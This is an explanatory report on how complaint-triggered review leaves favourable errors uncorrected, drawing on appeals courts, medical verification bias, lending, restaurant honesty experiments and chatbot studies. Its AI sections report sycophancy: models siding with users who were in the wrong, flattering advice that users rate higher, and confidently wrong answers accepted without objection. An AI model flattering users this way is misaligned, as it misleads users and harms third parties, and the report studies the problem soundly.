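# One-sided error correction: what oversight misses when only complaints trigger review

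## How complaints select the errors that get corrected

Complaint-triggered review means checking a decision or an answer only after someone has objected to it. Courts of appeal work this way, as do many exam boards, benefits offices, insurers and social media platforms. Someone decides many cases quickly, and the people who ask for a second look get a slower review. AI companies do something similar when they learn about bad answers from user reports. Political scientists usually call this "fire alarm" oversight. The term comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which contrasts it with "police patrol" oversight, where the overseer looks for problems without waiting for a complaint. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe the groups that trigger fire alarm oversight in the US Congress as those dissatisfied with an agency's decisions.

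There is a respectable economic case for reviewing decisions only when someone complains. People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong. Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that letting them start the review allows society to use their knowledge at low cost, because the higher tribunal hears only a fraction of cases. But this argument is about disappointed litigants, and some errors please the people they affect.

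Suppose two students hand in exam papers that both deserve 65. One gets 58 and asks for a re-mark. The other gets 72 and either doesn't notice the error or keeps quiet about it. Both marks are seven points out. The 58 is an adverse error, meaning one that the person concerned dislikes, while the 72 is a favourable error, which the person likes or at least doesn't mind.

An error that favours someone may still harm them later. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) followed high-school students in Los Angeles and Maryland whose teachers gave higher grades than test scores and other characteristics predicted. Students whose maths and English teachers were, on average, one standard deviation more generous scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on the next year's tests. One such teacher reduced their students' combined lifetime earnings by about $214,000 for each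 year of teaching. But teachers who turned Fs into Ds kept some students from repeating a year and slightly raised graduation rates. Denning and colleagues also cite evidence that students whose averages are higher by luck benefit in the long run, so the harm probably comes more from students studying less under an easy marker than from the undeserved grade itself.

The delayed cost can also be a debt. Tens of thousands of people in Britain who combined paid work with caring for someone went over the weekly earnings limit for Carer's Allowance, kept receiving it, and owed the money back without realising. Ministers blamed confusing guidance when they announced, in *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer’s Allowance*, that officials would review the cases of 185,000 carers. Sometimes the error harms a stranger. A driving examiner who passes a bad driver pleases the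 driver, and the people who later share the road with that driver never hear about the test.

### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions, of which 9,000 are right, 500 are too harsh and 500 are too generous. Its error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, is 10%, and it shows no overall bias toward harshness or generosity. Of the 500 people treated too harshly, 100 appeal and win. Another 400 people, whose decisions were correct, appeal and lose. One person who received too much reports the error, and the office corrects it.

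| | Too harsh | Too generous | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Corrected | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Left standing | 400 | 499 | 899 |

The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, is 100 out of 500, or 20%. Overturned decisions are about 1% of all decisions. An annual report could present either figure as the error rate, but the true error rate is 10%. It falls between the two only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the 400 people whose appeals failed had not appealed, the overturn rate would have been 100%, even though the original decisions would have been the same.

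The bottom row shows that the office started with no net bias and ends with 99 more generous errors than harsh ones, although nobody who made or reviewed a decision favoured anyone. If the office makes *h* harsh errors and *g* generous ones, and each harsh error has a chance *p* of being corrected and each generous one a chance *q*, the surplus of generous errors after correction is (1 − *q*)*g* − (1 − *p*)*h*. When *h* and *g* are equal, this simplifies to (*p* − *q*)*h*. Here *p* is 20% and *q* is 0.2%.

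Making appeals easier can greatly reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more one-sided. If all 500 harshly treated people appealed and won, the office would be left with 499 errors instead of 899, all of them decisions that were too lenient.

### Wrong estimates, changed incentives and drift

Three different things can go wrong here, and they need different repairs.

One problem is that corrected errors give a misleading estimate of the office's errors overall. Anyone who counts the corrected errors will find a hundred harsh ones for each generous one and conclude that the office is strict. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, call user feedback "severely selective" and of little use for estimating how many errors there are, though they point out that the number of successful appeals is still a lower bound on the true count.

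The incentive can change even if nobody counts anything. In the example, a harsh error is a hundred times as likely as a generous one to be returned to the official who made it. An official who turned all 500 harsh errors into generous ones would still have a 10% error rate but no successful appeals. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) builds a formal model around officials who give in to avoid a complaint.

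Judges in American criminal trials face the same incentive. A defendant can appeal a conviction, but the state cannot appeal an acquittal. *The Justice System in Jeopardy* (1998) summarises the argument Stith (1990) made in *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* that a trial judge who rules for the defence on close questions therefore leaves less for an appeal court to reverse. A judge could in theory favour the prosecution instead, so that a higher court could still correct the ruling, but the article considers this far less likely.

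When corrections also change the rule, the rule can drift. Stith's example is the test for whether a confession was voluntary. Defence lawyers rarely appeal over plainly voluntary confessions, so appeal judges see mostly doubtful ones. The judges may mistake the less voluntary of these for involuntary confessions and shift the legal standard accordingly. Meanwhile, rulings that wrongly favour the defence never reach them, except for some pretrial rulings that prosecutors can appeal, and can become accepted practice. The 1998 article presents all of this as an inference from who may appeal and gives no count of rulings.

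### Selective verification in medicine

Selective verification means checking the truth of only some cases, chosen by their result or by who objects. Medical statisticians have dealt with the resulting estimation problem for decades. In medicine the choice usually depends on the result. Doctors send patients with a worrying scan for a biopsy and send most of the others home. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows how the correction works on an invented screening programme.

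The programme scans 500 patients, and 100 of them have abnormal scans. Of those, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, then, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes correct for this by applying the cancer rate among each group's biopsied patients to the whole group. That gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. By this estimate, the scan catches 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

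The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. It is also fragile, because a single patient out of 500 can change the corrected sensitivity by ten percentage points. The corrected sensitivity would be 87% if the 40 biopsies in the normal group had found one cancer, and 77% if they had found two.

Appeals do worse on both counts. People object partly because they know or suspect that the decision was wrong, which the assumption rules out. Hardly anyone checks for generous errors. In the office example, the only confirmed one came from someone who volunteered it, so it gives no basis for estimating the total.

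Drift also occurs in medicine, where it can be worse than a loss of accuracy. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive artery test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients but 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing, among untested patients.

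Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how patients are selected for testing. Someone with a normal-looking trace gets the invasive test only if something else has alarmed the doctor, so among tested patients a normal trace can be associated with disease. Nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries, so the comparison in that group uses serious heart events within 30 days as a stand-in for disease. This is a real weakness, but models trained on the kinds of disease that do show on the trace still scored 0.68 to 0.71, so the stand-in probably did not cause the collapse.

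### How a lender's problem differs

Banks have a related problem in the opposite direction, because they see when they have been too generous but not when they have been too harsh. A loan they should not have made shows up as a default, without anyone having to complain. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), banks do not observe repayment or default for the people they refuse. A wrongful refusal therefore leaves no trace, and the applicant cannot prove that they would have paid.

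The share of cases whose outcomes are never observed can be very large. In the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans with a known outcome and 337,277 rejected applications without one. None of the 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660 led to a loan. Lenders have statistical methods for guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved, but *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), which re-examines the case of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, concludes that the data do not determine the quantity those methods are meant to correct for. Retraining on accepted applicants alone does not help. In a toy case in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), such retraining moves a model to the extreme of its permitted range because the accepted cases contain no data that would move it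 back.

The practical difference is whether the evidence needed to check the decision already exists. To learn whether it was wrong to refuse an applicant, the lender would have to make a loan it expects to lose money on and wait to see whether the borrower repays. Anyone who wants to check an over-marked exam script can mark it again, because the script has been kept.

### Checking at random

A random audit does this by checking cases drawn by chance, whether or not anyone objected. Suppose the office audits 500 of its 10,000 decisions, which takes about as many reviews as the appeals did. It should find around 25 harsh errors and 25 generous ones, giving an estimated error rate of 10%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. It would correct only about 50 errors, whereas the same number of appeals corrected 100. Shavell's point that appeals are the more efficient way to fix mistakes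 therefore still holds, even though they are a bad way to count them.

Reviewers can easily combine checks of the cases that draw complaints with checks of a random sample of the rest. In a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, every child who screened positive had a confirmatory heart scan, and so did a random sample of those who screened negative. The random sample makes it possible to estimate how many cases the screening missed.

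What an audit finds depends on what the auditor counts as a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues warn that auditors who use the same rulebook as the system they measure will share its misreadings. Complaints, by contrast, can reveal faults that nobody had thought to look for. Largely for this reason, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose collecting reports from the public about AI systems in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, while conceding that such reports are "one-sided" by design. An audit also doesn't change the officials' incentive unless its findings have consequences for them.

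### When approval becomes the training target

Developers of AI assistants also use people's reactions to change the system directly. A reward signal is the score that a model is trained to increase, such as one based on users' ratings. Preference data record which of two or more answers people liked better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, or that a second model, fitted to preference data, predicts they would rate highly.

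When a user asks whether a weak business plan is sound and a model calls it brilliant, the user has received a favourable error. This is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or praises a user when the facts call for correction. In the benefits office, a favourable error only goes uncorrected. Here, the pleased user may also rate the answer highly, and training then makes similar answers more likely, even if the model has no wish to avoid complaints. The strength of this effect should depend on who rates the answers. A hired rater with time to check the facts and no stake in the business plan should be less likely to reward false praise than the plan's author.

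### When the problem disappears

Complaints don't skew the remaining errors toward one side if every error hurts somebody who can see it and has standing to object (the right to demand a review). A lawsuit over money comes close. Any mistake about the sum costs one side what it gives the other, both sides have followed the case, and either may appeal. If each side successfully challenged a fifth of the errors against it, the example's 500 errors in each direction would fall to 400. The remaining errors would favor neither side, though there would still be many of them and the overturn rate would still not equal the error rate.

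Complaints correct errors in both directions only when each kind of error harms someone who knows about it and has the right to challenge it. If any part of this condition is missing, correction becomes one-sided again. Prosecutors can see a wrongful acquittal but have no right to appeal it. Students who lose a prize to an over-marked classmate might be entitled to complain, but they have never seen the classmate's script. The carers were themselves harmed but did not know it.

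Two sides with the same right to appeal may use it unequally. *The Economics of Appeals* (2026) models what each side in a civil case gives up by appealing, and finds that plaintiffs are reluctant to appeal while defendants are biased towards it. If that holds in practice, civil courts would correct fewer of their mistakes against plaintiffs than against defendants, even when both sides are well informed.

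## What people report and what they let pass: experiments and chatbot logs

The correction rates in the example above, one in five for harsh errors and one in five hundred for generous ones, are assumptions. Much of the argument depends on the gap between them, so it matters how real people behave when an error goes their way.

A favourable error can go uncorrected because the person it benefits never looks hard enough to find it, or because they find it and keep quiet. An office can help people who haven't looked by showing them the facts, but that does nothing about people who already know.

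### Bad news gets a second look

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied the failure to look for errors. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), they told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. According to Decision Science News, in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, some participants heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others heard that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, but it was good news for one group and bad news for the other.

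The people with bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished, and more of them retested themselves. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more things in their recent lives that might have distorted the result. The people with good news had just as much reason to wonder whether the strip would still turn green, but they stopped looking sooner.

Some of this extra checking may be sensible, since anyone who believes a deficiency is rare should doubt a bad result more than a good one. But the motive hardly matters for complaint-triggered review. If people check only their bad results, mistaken bad results come to light more often than mistaken good ones, even when everyone is honest.

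Ditto and Lopez measured private checking. Their participants did not have to go to an official, fill in a form or accuse anyone of a mistake. A formal complaint takes more effort than dipping a strip again, so the experiment is evidence only about the step before a complaint, when people decide whether there is anything to complain about.

### Customers who get too much change

Restaurants offer a way to study people who probably do know about an error in their favor. *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013) reports a field experiment in Israel in which customers who paid in cash were deliberately given too much change. The customers sat at tables of one or two, and the excess was 10 or 40 shekels, about $3 or $12. Of 192 customers, 128 kept the money.

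Customers returned the larger sum much more often than the smaller one. Azar and colleagues point out that the difference is hard to interpret, because people are also less likely to notice 10 extra shekels than 40. Some of the 128 may have put the change away without counting it.

Tobol, Siniver and Yaniv (2022), in *Do restaurant customers who receive an unreasonably low bill bring it to…*, tried to rule out the possibility that customers don't notice the error. They used only customers who sat alone and had ordered exactly two items, such as a coffee and a toasted sandwich, and left one item off each bill. The omission was hard to overlook with so small an order, but 169 of 278 customers said nothing. Customers reported the error twice as often when the missing item was the more expensive one.

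People who paid by card also owned up much more often than people who paid in cash. Tobol and colleagues consider the possibility that some customers chose cash because they had already decided to keep quiet.

*A field experiment on dishonesty* (Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek, 2021) reports a Czech replication with a very different overall return rate. In October 2019, waiters in two Brno restaurants deliberately handed customers either 20 or 100 crowns too much (roughly €0.80 or €4), and 153 of the 219 customers gave the money back. Customers again returned the larger sum more often, at 80% against 62% for the smaller one.

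| Study | Error in the customer's favour | Customers | Said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | Too much change | 192 | 128 (67%) |
| Tobol and colleagues | One item missing from the bill | 278 | 169 (61%) |
| Procházka and colleagues | Too much change | 219 | 66 (30%) |

Procházka and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. Their customers paid at the bar, face to face with the waiter, and had to decide on the spot, while the Israeli customers sat at their tables and had time to think. The sums and the countries also differed. Inattention should have played a smaller part in the Czech study, because waiters were told to skip customers who were on the phone or deep in conversation, and the researchers excluded two people who never looked at their change. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

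These results support a weaker version of the premise of one-sided correction than the office example did. Many people keep quiet about an error that benefits them, including many who must have seen it. But even in the restaurant where customers were least forthcoming, a third corrected the mistake, which is far more than one in five hundred. Honesty is unusually easy in a restaurant, because the customer only has to say a few words to someone nearby and can picture the waiter having to make up the difference. Someone overpaid by a benefits office may have to ring a helpline, and may then be told to repay months of money they have already spent.

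Regular customers also have more to lose from looking dishonest. In Brno, every repeat customer who received the larger sum returned it, compared with 71% of those the waiters took to be first-time visitors.

All three experiments also lack a comparison group of short-changed customers, so they measure how often people report errors in their favour but not how often they report errors against them. Most people who notice they are 40 shekels short will probably say so. For correction to be even-handed, two thirds of short-changed customers would have to say nothing in a setting like the Israeli cash experiment, but only 30% in one like Brno. That seems very unlikely in the Israeli case and less so in Brno, at least for a sum as small as 20 crowns.

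### How people rate advice that flatters them

A diner with an extra 40 shekels can detect the error by counting the money, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they behaved badly in a quarrel usually has no way to tell whether a reassuring answer is wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They used only posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

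Reddit voters are not an authority on ethics, and Cheng and colleagues say their human answers probably reflect American norms. But the person who wrote the post did not control the verdict, so the 51% is a rough measure of how often the models erred in the poster's favour, and it does not depend on users objecting.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to see how people respond to such answers. In one, 804 participants read a dispute of this kind and imagined being the person in the wrong. Each then read either an AI answer that backed that person's behaviour or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to flatter and another to be more candid, and checked that the flattering version endorsed people's actions about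 as often as commercial models did.

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. Those who received flattery considered themselves more in the right, by about 2 points in the reading experiment and 1 point in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. In both experiments they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which flattery again made people less willing to take responsibility.

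The 9% difference is modest. In the live chats it came to about half a point, which implies that candid answers scored around 5 out of 7, so people evidently did not mind disagreement very much. A developer who looked only for angry complaints would probably notice little difference between the two chatbots, but one who compared their average scores would choose the flattering one.

Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so nobody knowingly chose flattery over candour. They were marking the only advice they had received, and the flattering advice had also changed what they believed about the quarrel. Someone who has just become more convinced that they were right will naturally think well of an answer that agrees. This is a difference from the restaurant, where the extra money doesn't alter the customer's idea of what the meal cost. (A later section looks at how far people favour agreement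 when they choose between answers shown together.)

No one knows who was at fault in the conflicts that participants described in the live experiment, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some of the people the chatbot backed may well have been in the right, so the live chats show that people like support, whether or not they deserve it. The reading experiment had an outside verdict on who was at fault, but participants were judging someone else's quarrel. The similar results make it less likely that either weakness fully explains them, although both experiments measured what people said they would do and did not follow them afterwards.

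Much of the harm may fall on the other person in the quarrel. They don't get the apology. They are also the one person who might have objected to the advice that made it less likely, but they never see the conversation. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to discuss their point of view.

### Silence in a hundred thousand conversations

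In experiments like these, researchers ask everyone for a rating, but in ordinary use people mostly don't say whether an answer was good. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to find out how many bad answers go unreported.

Potts and Sudhof used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations, which took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and conversations already tagged as adversarial or explicit, then randomly sampled 100,000 of the remaining English conversations. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, to judge whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

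A failure counted as visible if the user corrected the model, showed frustration, repeated the request or otherwise changed their behaviour in response. It counted as invisible if the answer was wrong, off-target or inadequate and the user gave no sign of noticing. Conversations in which the user caught some problems and missed others counted as mixed.

By this measure, 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations failed: 7,632 (12%) visibly, 49,368 (79%) invisibly and 5,557 (9%) in a mixed way. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that relies on users' overt reactions would catch only 12% of failures. But the mixed conversations also contain a reaction, so such a system could flag 21% of the failed conversations, although it would still miss some of what went wrong in the mixed ones.

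Some of the other 79% may be adverse errors that users didn't report, rather than favourable ones. Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation can belong to more than one. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing before their problem is solved. That user may have been annoyed, bored or interrupted. If they were annoyed, they suffered an adverse error and didn't report it, like the 400 people in the office example who never appealed.

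Two other types more closely resemble the favourable errors this report covers. In a "confidence trap", the model confidently gives wrong information and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", the model answers a different question from the one asked, but plausibly enough that the user doesn't object. Each is more common than all the visible failures combined, which is better evidence for the premise than the headline figure.

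#### Conversations with only one message

Potts and Sudhof's definition creates another difficulty because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message. These users had almost no way to react visibly, since a reaction would have to come in a second message. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several turns, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

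They take this to show that single-message conversations do not account for most of the invisible failures, but their own figures suggest the opposite. The whole sample had 13,189 visible and mixed failures. If invisible failures make up half of the failures in longer conversations, those conversations contain about as many invisible failures as visible and mixed ones, so roughly 13,000 at most. That leaves at least 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, or nearly three quarters, in conversations where the user never wrote again.

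The 50% figure is therefore more useful for judging how people behave. When users kept talking, they showed some reaction in about half of the failed conversations. That is much more than 12% would suggest, though many failures still drew no reaction. The users who left still matter to a company trying to count its errors, because someone who leaves after one bad answer gives it no more information than someone who leaves happy.

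#### Models as judges

The failure labels are only as reliable as the models that assigned them. Three models tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the AI or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation had failed.

In a trial on 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when they used this method, compared with 86% when they read the transcripts directly. This is why Potts and Sudhof chose the tag reports. But two judges who read the same summary will tend to agree more than two who each interpret a long conversation, and they can agree on a mistake already in the summary.

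Agreement on the individual tags is more informative. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.70 on whether the user had corrected the AI but only 0.49 on whether the AI had made a factual error. They recognised complaints more reliably than mistakes, so the count of visible failures is probably sounder than the count of invisible ones, which rests entirely on the models' assessment that something was wrong.

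This problem would have to be very large to overturn the main result. If half of the invisible failures were false alarms and all the visible ones were genuine, invisible failures would still make up 65% of the total. But in the longer conversations, their share would fall from half to a third.

The kind of failure also varied with the subject of the conversation. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can often spot a mistake and are inclined to say so. Silent mismatches were closely associated with creative writing, where a mistake doesn't make a program crash. This pattern is consistent with people mostly reporting the errors they can see, so a developer who counts complaints will get a better picture of how well its model codes than of how well it writes short stories.

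#### Newer models, but no users

To test whether better models would change these results, Potts and Sudhof had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and two recent Claude models, including Opus 4.6 itself, answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The original answers had failed in 41.7% of cases. The newer models failed in under 10%, and the vast majority of their failures were again invisible.

The fall in failures is large enough to be convincing, even though the judge model was grading its own answers and those of other models from the same period. The evidence that the failures stayed invisible is much weaker, because the people who wrote the prompts in 2023 and 2024 never saw the new answers and so could not object to them. A real test would need live users, and it could easily come out either way, because a newer model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, but its users may have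 learned to be more suspicious.

### Conversations that get a thumbs up

Some users give Claude's developer, Anthropic, feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to examine how people rate conversations that may be harming them.

The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation may distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Beliefs may be distorted when the model agrees that the government is plotting against the user, and values when the user lets the model decide who is a good person or what is right. Actions may be distorted when the model makes personal decisions for the user or writes messages to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from December 2025. The most common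 kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

The ratings came from a different sample, of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of them. They therefore use ratings mainly to express approval, and can give a thumbs up to favourable errors too.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, for all three forms of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share was still above the baseline when a user seemed to have taken on a false belief, but well below it when a user had acted on the model's advice or adopted its moral judgement in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values.

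The most interesting result for this subject is that people who regret an action know they received bad help, but people who have adopted a false belief don't. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy is pleased and writes things like "you've opened my eyes". A person who has upset their family by sending a message written by Claude writes that they should have listened to their own intuition.

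Part of that contrast comes from the method. Sharma and colleagues identified regretted actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press the thumbs-up button. The low ratings confirm that users punish errors they recognise, but don't show how often users recognise them. Signs of an adopted false belief appeared in 0.048% of the ordinary December conversations, and signs of a regretted or otherwise distorted action in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures likely lower bounds, because many people who regret an action never return to the chatbot to say so.

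#### Reasons for caution about the ratings

People choose whether to rate a conversation. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that those who do may not be typical users, and that they probably rate conversations that stood out as especially helpful or especially bad. A user who was mildly misled and mildly satisfied may never appear in the data. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer to the same question, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues' experiments supply.

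Timing may also explain part of the result. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025, so they were more likely to come from months when ratings were higher overall. That alone could put their approval rate as much as four percentage points above the average for the whole period. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so a shift in what people talk about is an unlikely explanation, but ruling out a general rise in approval would require comparing ratings within each month.

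Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is a lenient test, since the model could rate a conversation moderate when a human rated it mild, and the two would still count as agreeing.

Disempowerment potential isn't always an error. Someone who asks for a complete plan and gets one may be pleased because the plan is good. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and wanting to leave some decisions to somebody else isn't obviously a mistake. This objection is weaker for the results on false beliefs, because a person's approval doesn't improve an answer that wrongly persuaded them their relatives were spying on them.

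### From users' ratings to a preference model

A user's thumbs up affects a model only if the developer uses it in training, as OpenAI did with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Many developers also take a reward signal from a preference model, a second model trained on preference data. If users like answers that may harm them, a preference model could learn to give those answers high scores.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a bad answer, such as a request to confirm a dubious belief or to make a personal decision for the user. They kept the 360 that most readily drew such answers from a model told to be as validating and directive as possible. These conversations were meant to give the preference model plenty of opportunities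 to go wrong, and they are not typical of what users write.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment. The researchers used the preference model to pick the highest-rated answer from progressively larger sets of these answers. The model's ratings affect the result more when there are more answers to pick from, so this imitates the effect of training a model increasingly hard on the same reward signal.

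The share of disempowering answers among the preference model's top choices hardly rose or fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. It should have risen if the model had favoured such answers, as users apparently did. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the share for a chooser that always picked a disempowering answer when there was one, and for another that always avoided them.

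This is moderately good news, because the preference model did not noticeably amplify whatever users rate highly, perhaps because it was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as approval. But it did not offer protection either. If Sonnet 4.5 already tended to give disempowering answers to such prompts, training on this reward signal would have left that tendency about the same. The test covers one company's preference model and one set of artificial conversations, so it is weak evidence about a developer that relies more heavily on raw ratings.

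The judging may also partly explain the flat result. Sharma and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 sometimes classified answers differently with no apparent difference between them. Such errors tend to hide a real preference. In other cases, it classified two answers with identical advice differently because only one included a phrase such as "you know best".

One of their examples shows how awkward the category can be. A worker who has a report due at five o'clock and has not eaten by one asks the chatbot to decide what they should do. Both candidate answers tell the worker to stop and eat. The preference model gave 0.838 to the answer that only issues the instruction and −0.139 to the one that also asks what sounds more doable. The first answer counts as supporting disempowerment, but a hungry person with a deadline might reasonably prefer it too.

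## Police complaints in Los Angeles and the official who avoids them

Officials who handle hundreds of applications soon notice that refusals cause trouble and approvals don't. Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, worked out in 2003 how a sensible official would respond. He also studied the Los Angeles Police Department, which made complaints much more dangerous to an officer's career in 1998 and much less so in 2002.

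### Why the official gives in

In Prendergast's model, an official decides whether to grant an applicant a benefit, such as a visa. Half the applicants deserve it. The official looks into each case and forms a view, which is right with probability *q*. Applicants know whether they deserve the benefit, but they all want it equally.

The employer can investigate any decision, at a cost, and penalises the official if it was wrong. Applicants who get the benefit never complain. Those rightly refused don't either, because Prendergast assumes that complaining has a small cost and that an investigation always finds the truth. Every complaint therefore comes from someone who was wrongly refused.

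Suppose the official believes that an applicant doesn't qualify. If the official refuses and is mistaken, the applicant will complain. If the official grants the benefit anyway, the only danger is that the employer happens to check a decision nobody has complained about. Let *c* be the share of complaints that the employer investigates and *g* the share of grants. The official has no reason to give in as long as

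(1 − *q*) × *c* ≤ *q* × *g*

The left side is the chance of a penalty for an honest refusal, and the right side is the chance of a penalty for giving in.

Suppose the official is right 80% of the time, and the cost of checking rises with the square of the share of cases checked. If the official is honest, the employer does best to check each kind of decision as often as that kind is wrong. All complaints are valid, so it investigates all of them, and a fifth of grants are mistaken, so it checks a fifth of grants. Now consider an official who believes a request should be refused. Refusing carries a 20% chance of a penalty, because the official is wrong 20% of the time and is then certain to be penalized. Giving in is a mistake 80% of the time, but the employer checks only one grant in five, so the chance of a penalty is 16%.

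The official therefore grants the benefit to someone who probably doesn't deserve it. With these checking costs, the condition reduces to 1 ≤ *q*, so even a skilled official has a reason to give in unless they never make mistakes. A patent examiner who fears reversal on appeal may have a similar incentive, and training an AI model on approval could produce the same behavior without any fear of reversal.

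The model assumes that officials dislike being investigated. Prendergast says that a companion article derives this dislike from ordinary ambition. Because complaints point to errors, an investigation brings bad news on average, even if the employer rewards good decisions as much as it punishes bad ones.

### Ignoring valid complaints on purpose

An employer who foresees all this can make refusals safer or undeserved grants riskier, and Prendergast shows that the best policy does both. For the official who is right 80% of the time, it means investigating about 95% of valid complaints and 24% of grants. The two policies compare as follows for 1,000 decisions, made up of 500 grants and 500 refusals.

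| | Best checks if honesty were guaranteed | Checks that keep the official honest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints investigated | 100 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Grants investigated | 100 of 500 | 119 of 500 |
| Wrongful refusals corrected | 100 | 95 |
| Undeserved grants corrected | 20 | 24 |
| All errors corrected | 120 | 119 |

Under the first policy, the official would start giving in, and the figures in its column would no longer hold. The second policy is therefore not necessarily bad management, even though it takes 14 more investigations and corrects one fewer error.

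Less accurate officials have more to fear from complaints, so the employer has to protect them more by investigating fewer. If an official is right only 60% of the time, the employer would investigate just 79% of valid complaints. The people with the worst officials are the most likely to have a valid complaint ignored. But in Prendergast's example, when even careful work would leave an official right less than 53% of the time, the employer stops trying to encourage it. Officials then have no penalties to avoid, so the employer can go back to investigating every complaint.

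Delay helps for the same reason. An official who spends longer on a case becomes more certain of the answer and worries less about complaints, so the employer may want decisions to take longer than the facts alone would justify.

The final result is what Prendergast calls bias against consumers. After corrections, 571 of the 1,000 applicants get the benefit under the second policy, compared with 580 under the first. But only 500 deserved it, so applicants as a group still get more than they should under both policies.

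An employer may also want unsympathetic officials. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) explains this with a shop assistant who makes random mistakes when giving change. If customers correct only the mistakes that cost them money, they benefit from a careless assistant, so an assistant who cares a great deal about them has less reason to count carefully than one who doesn't.

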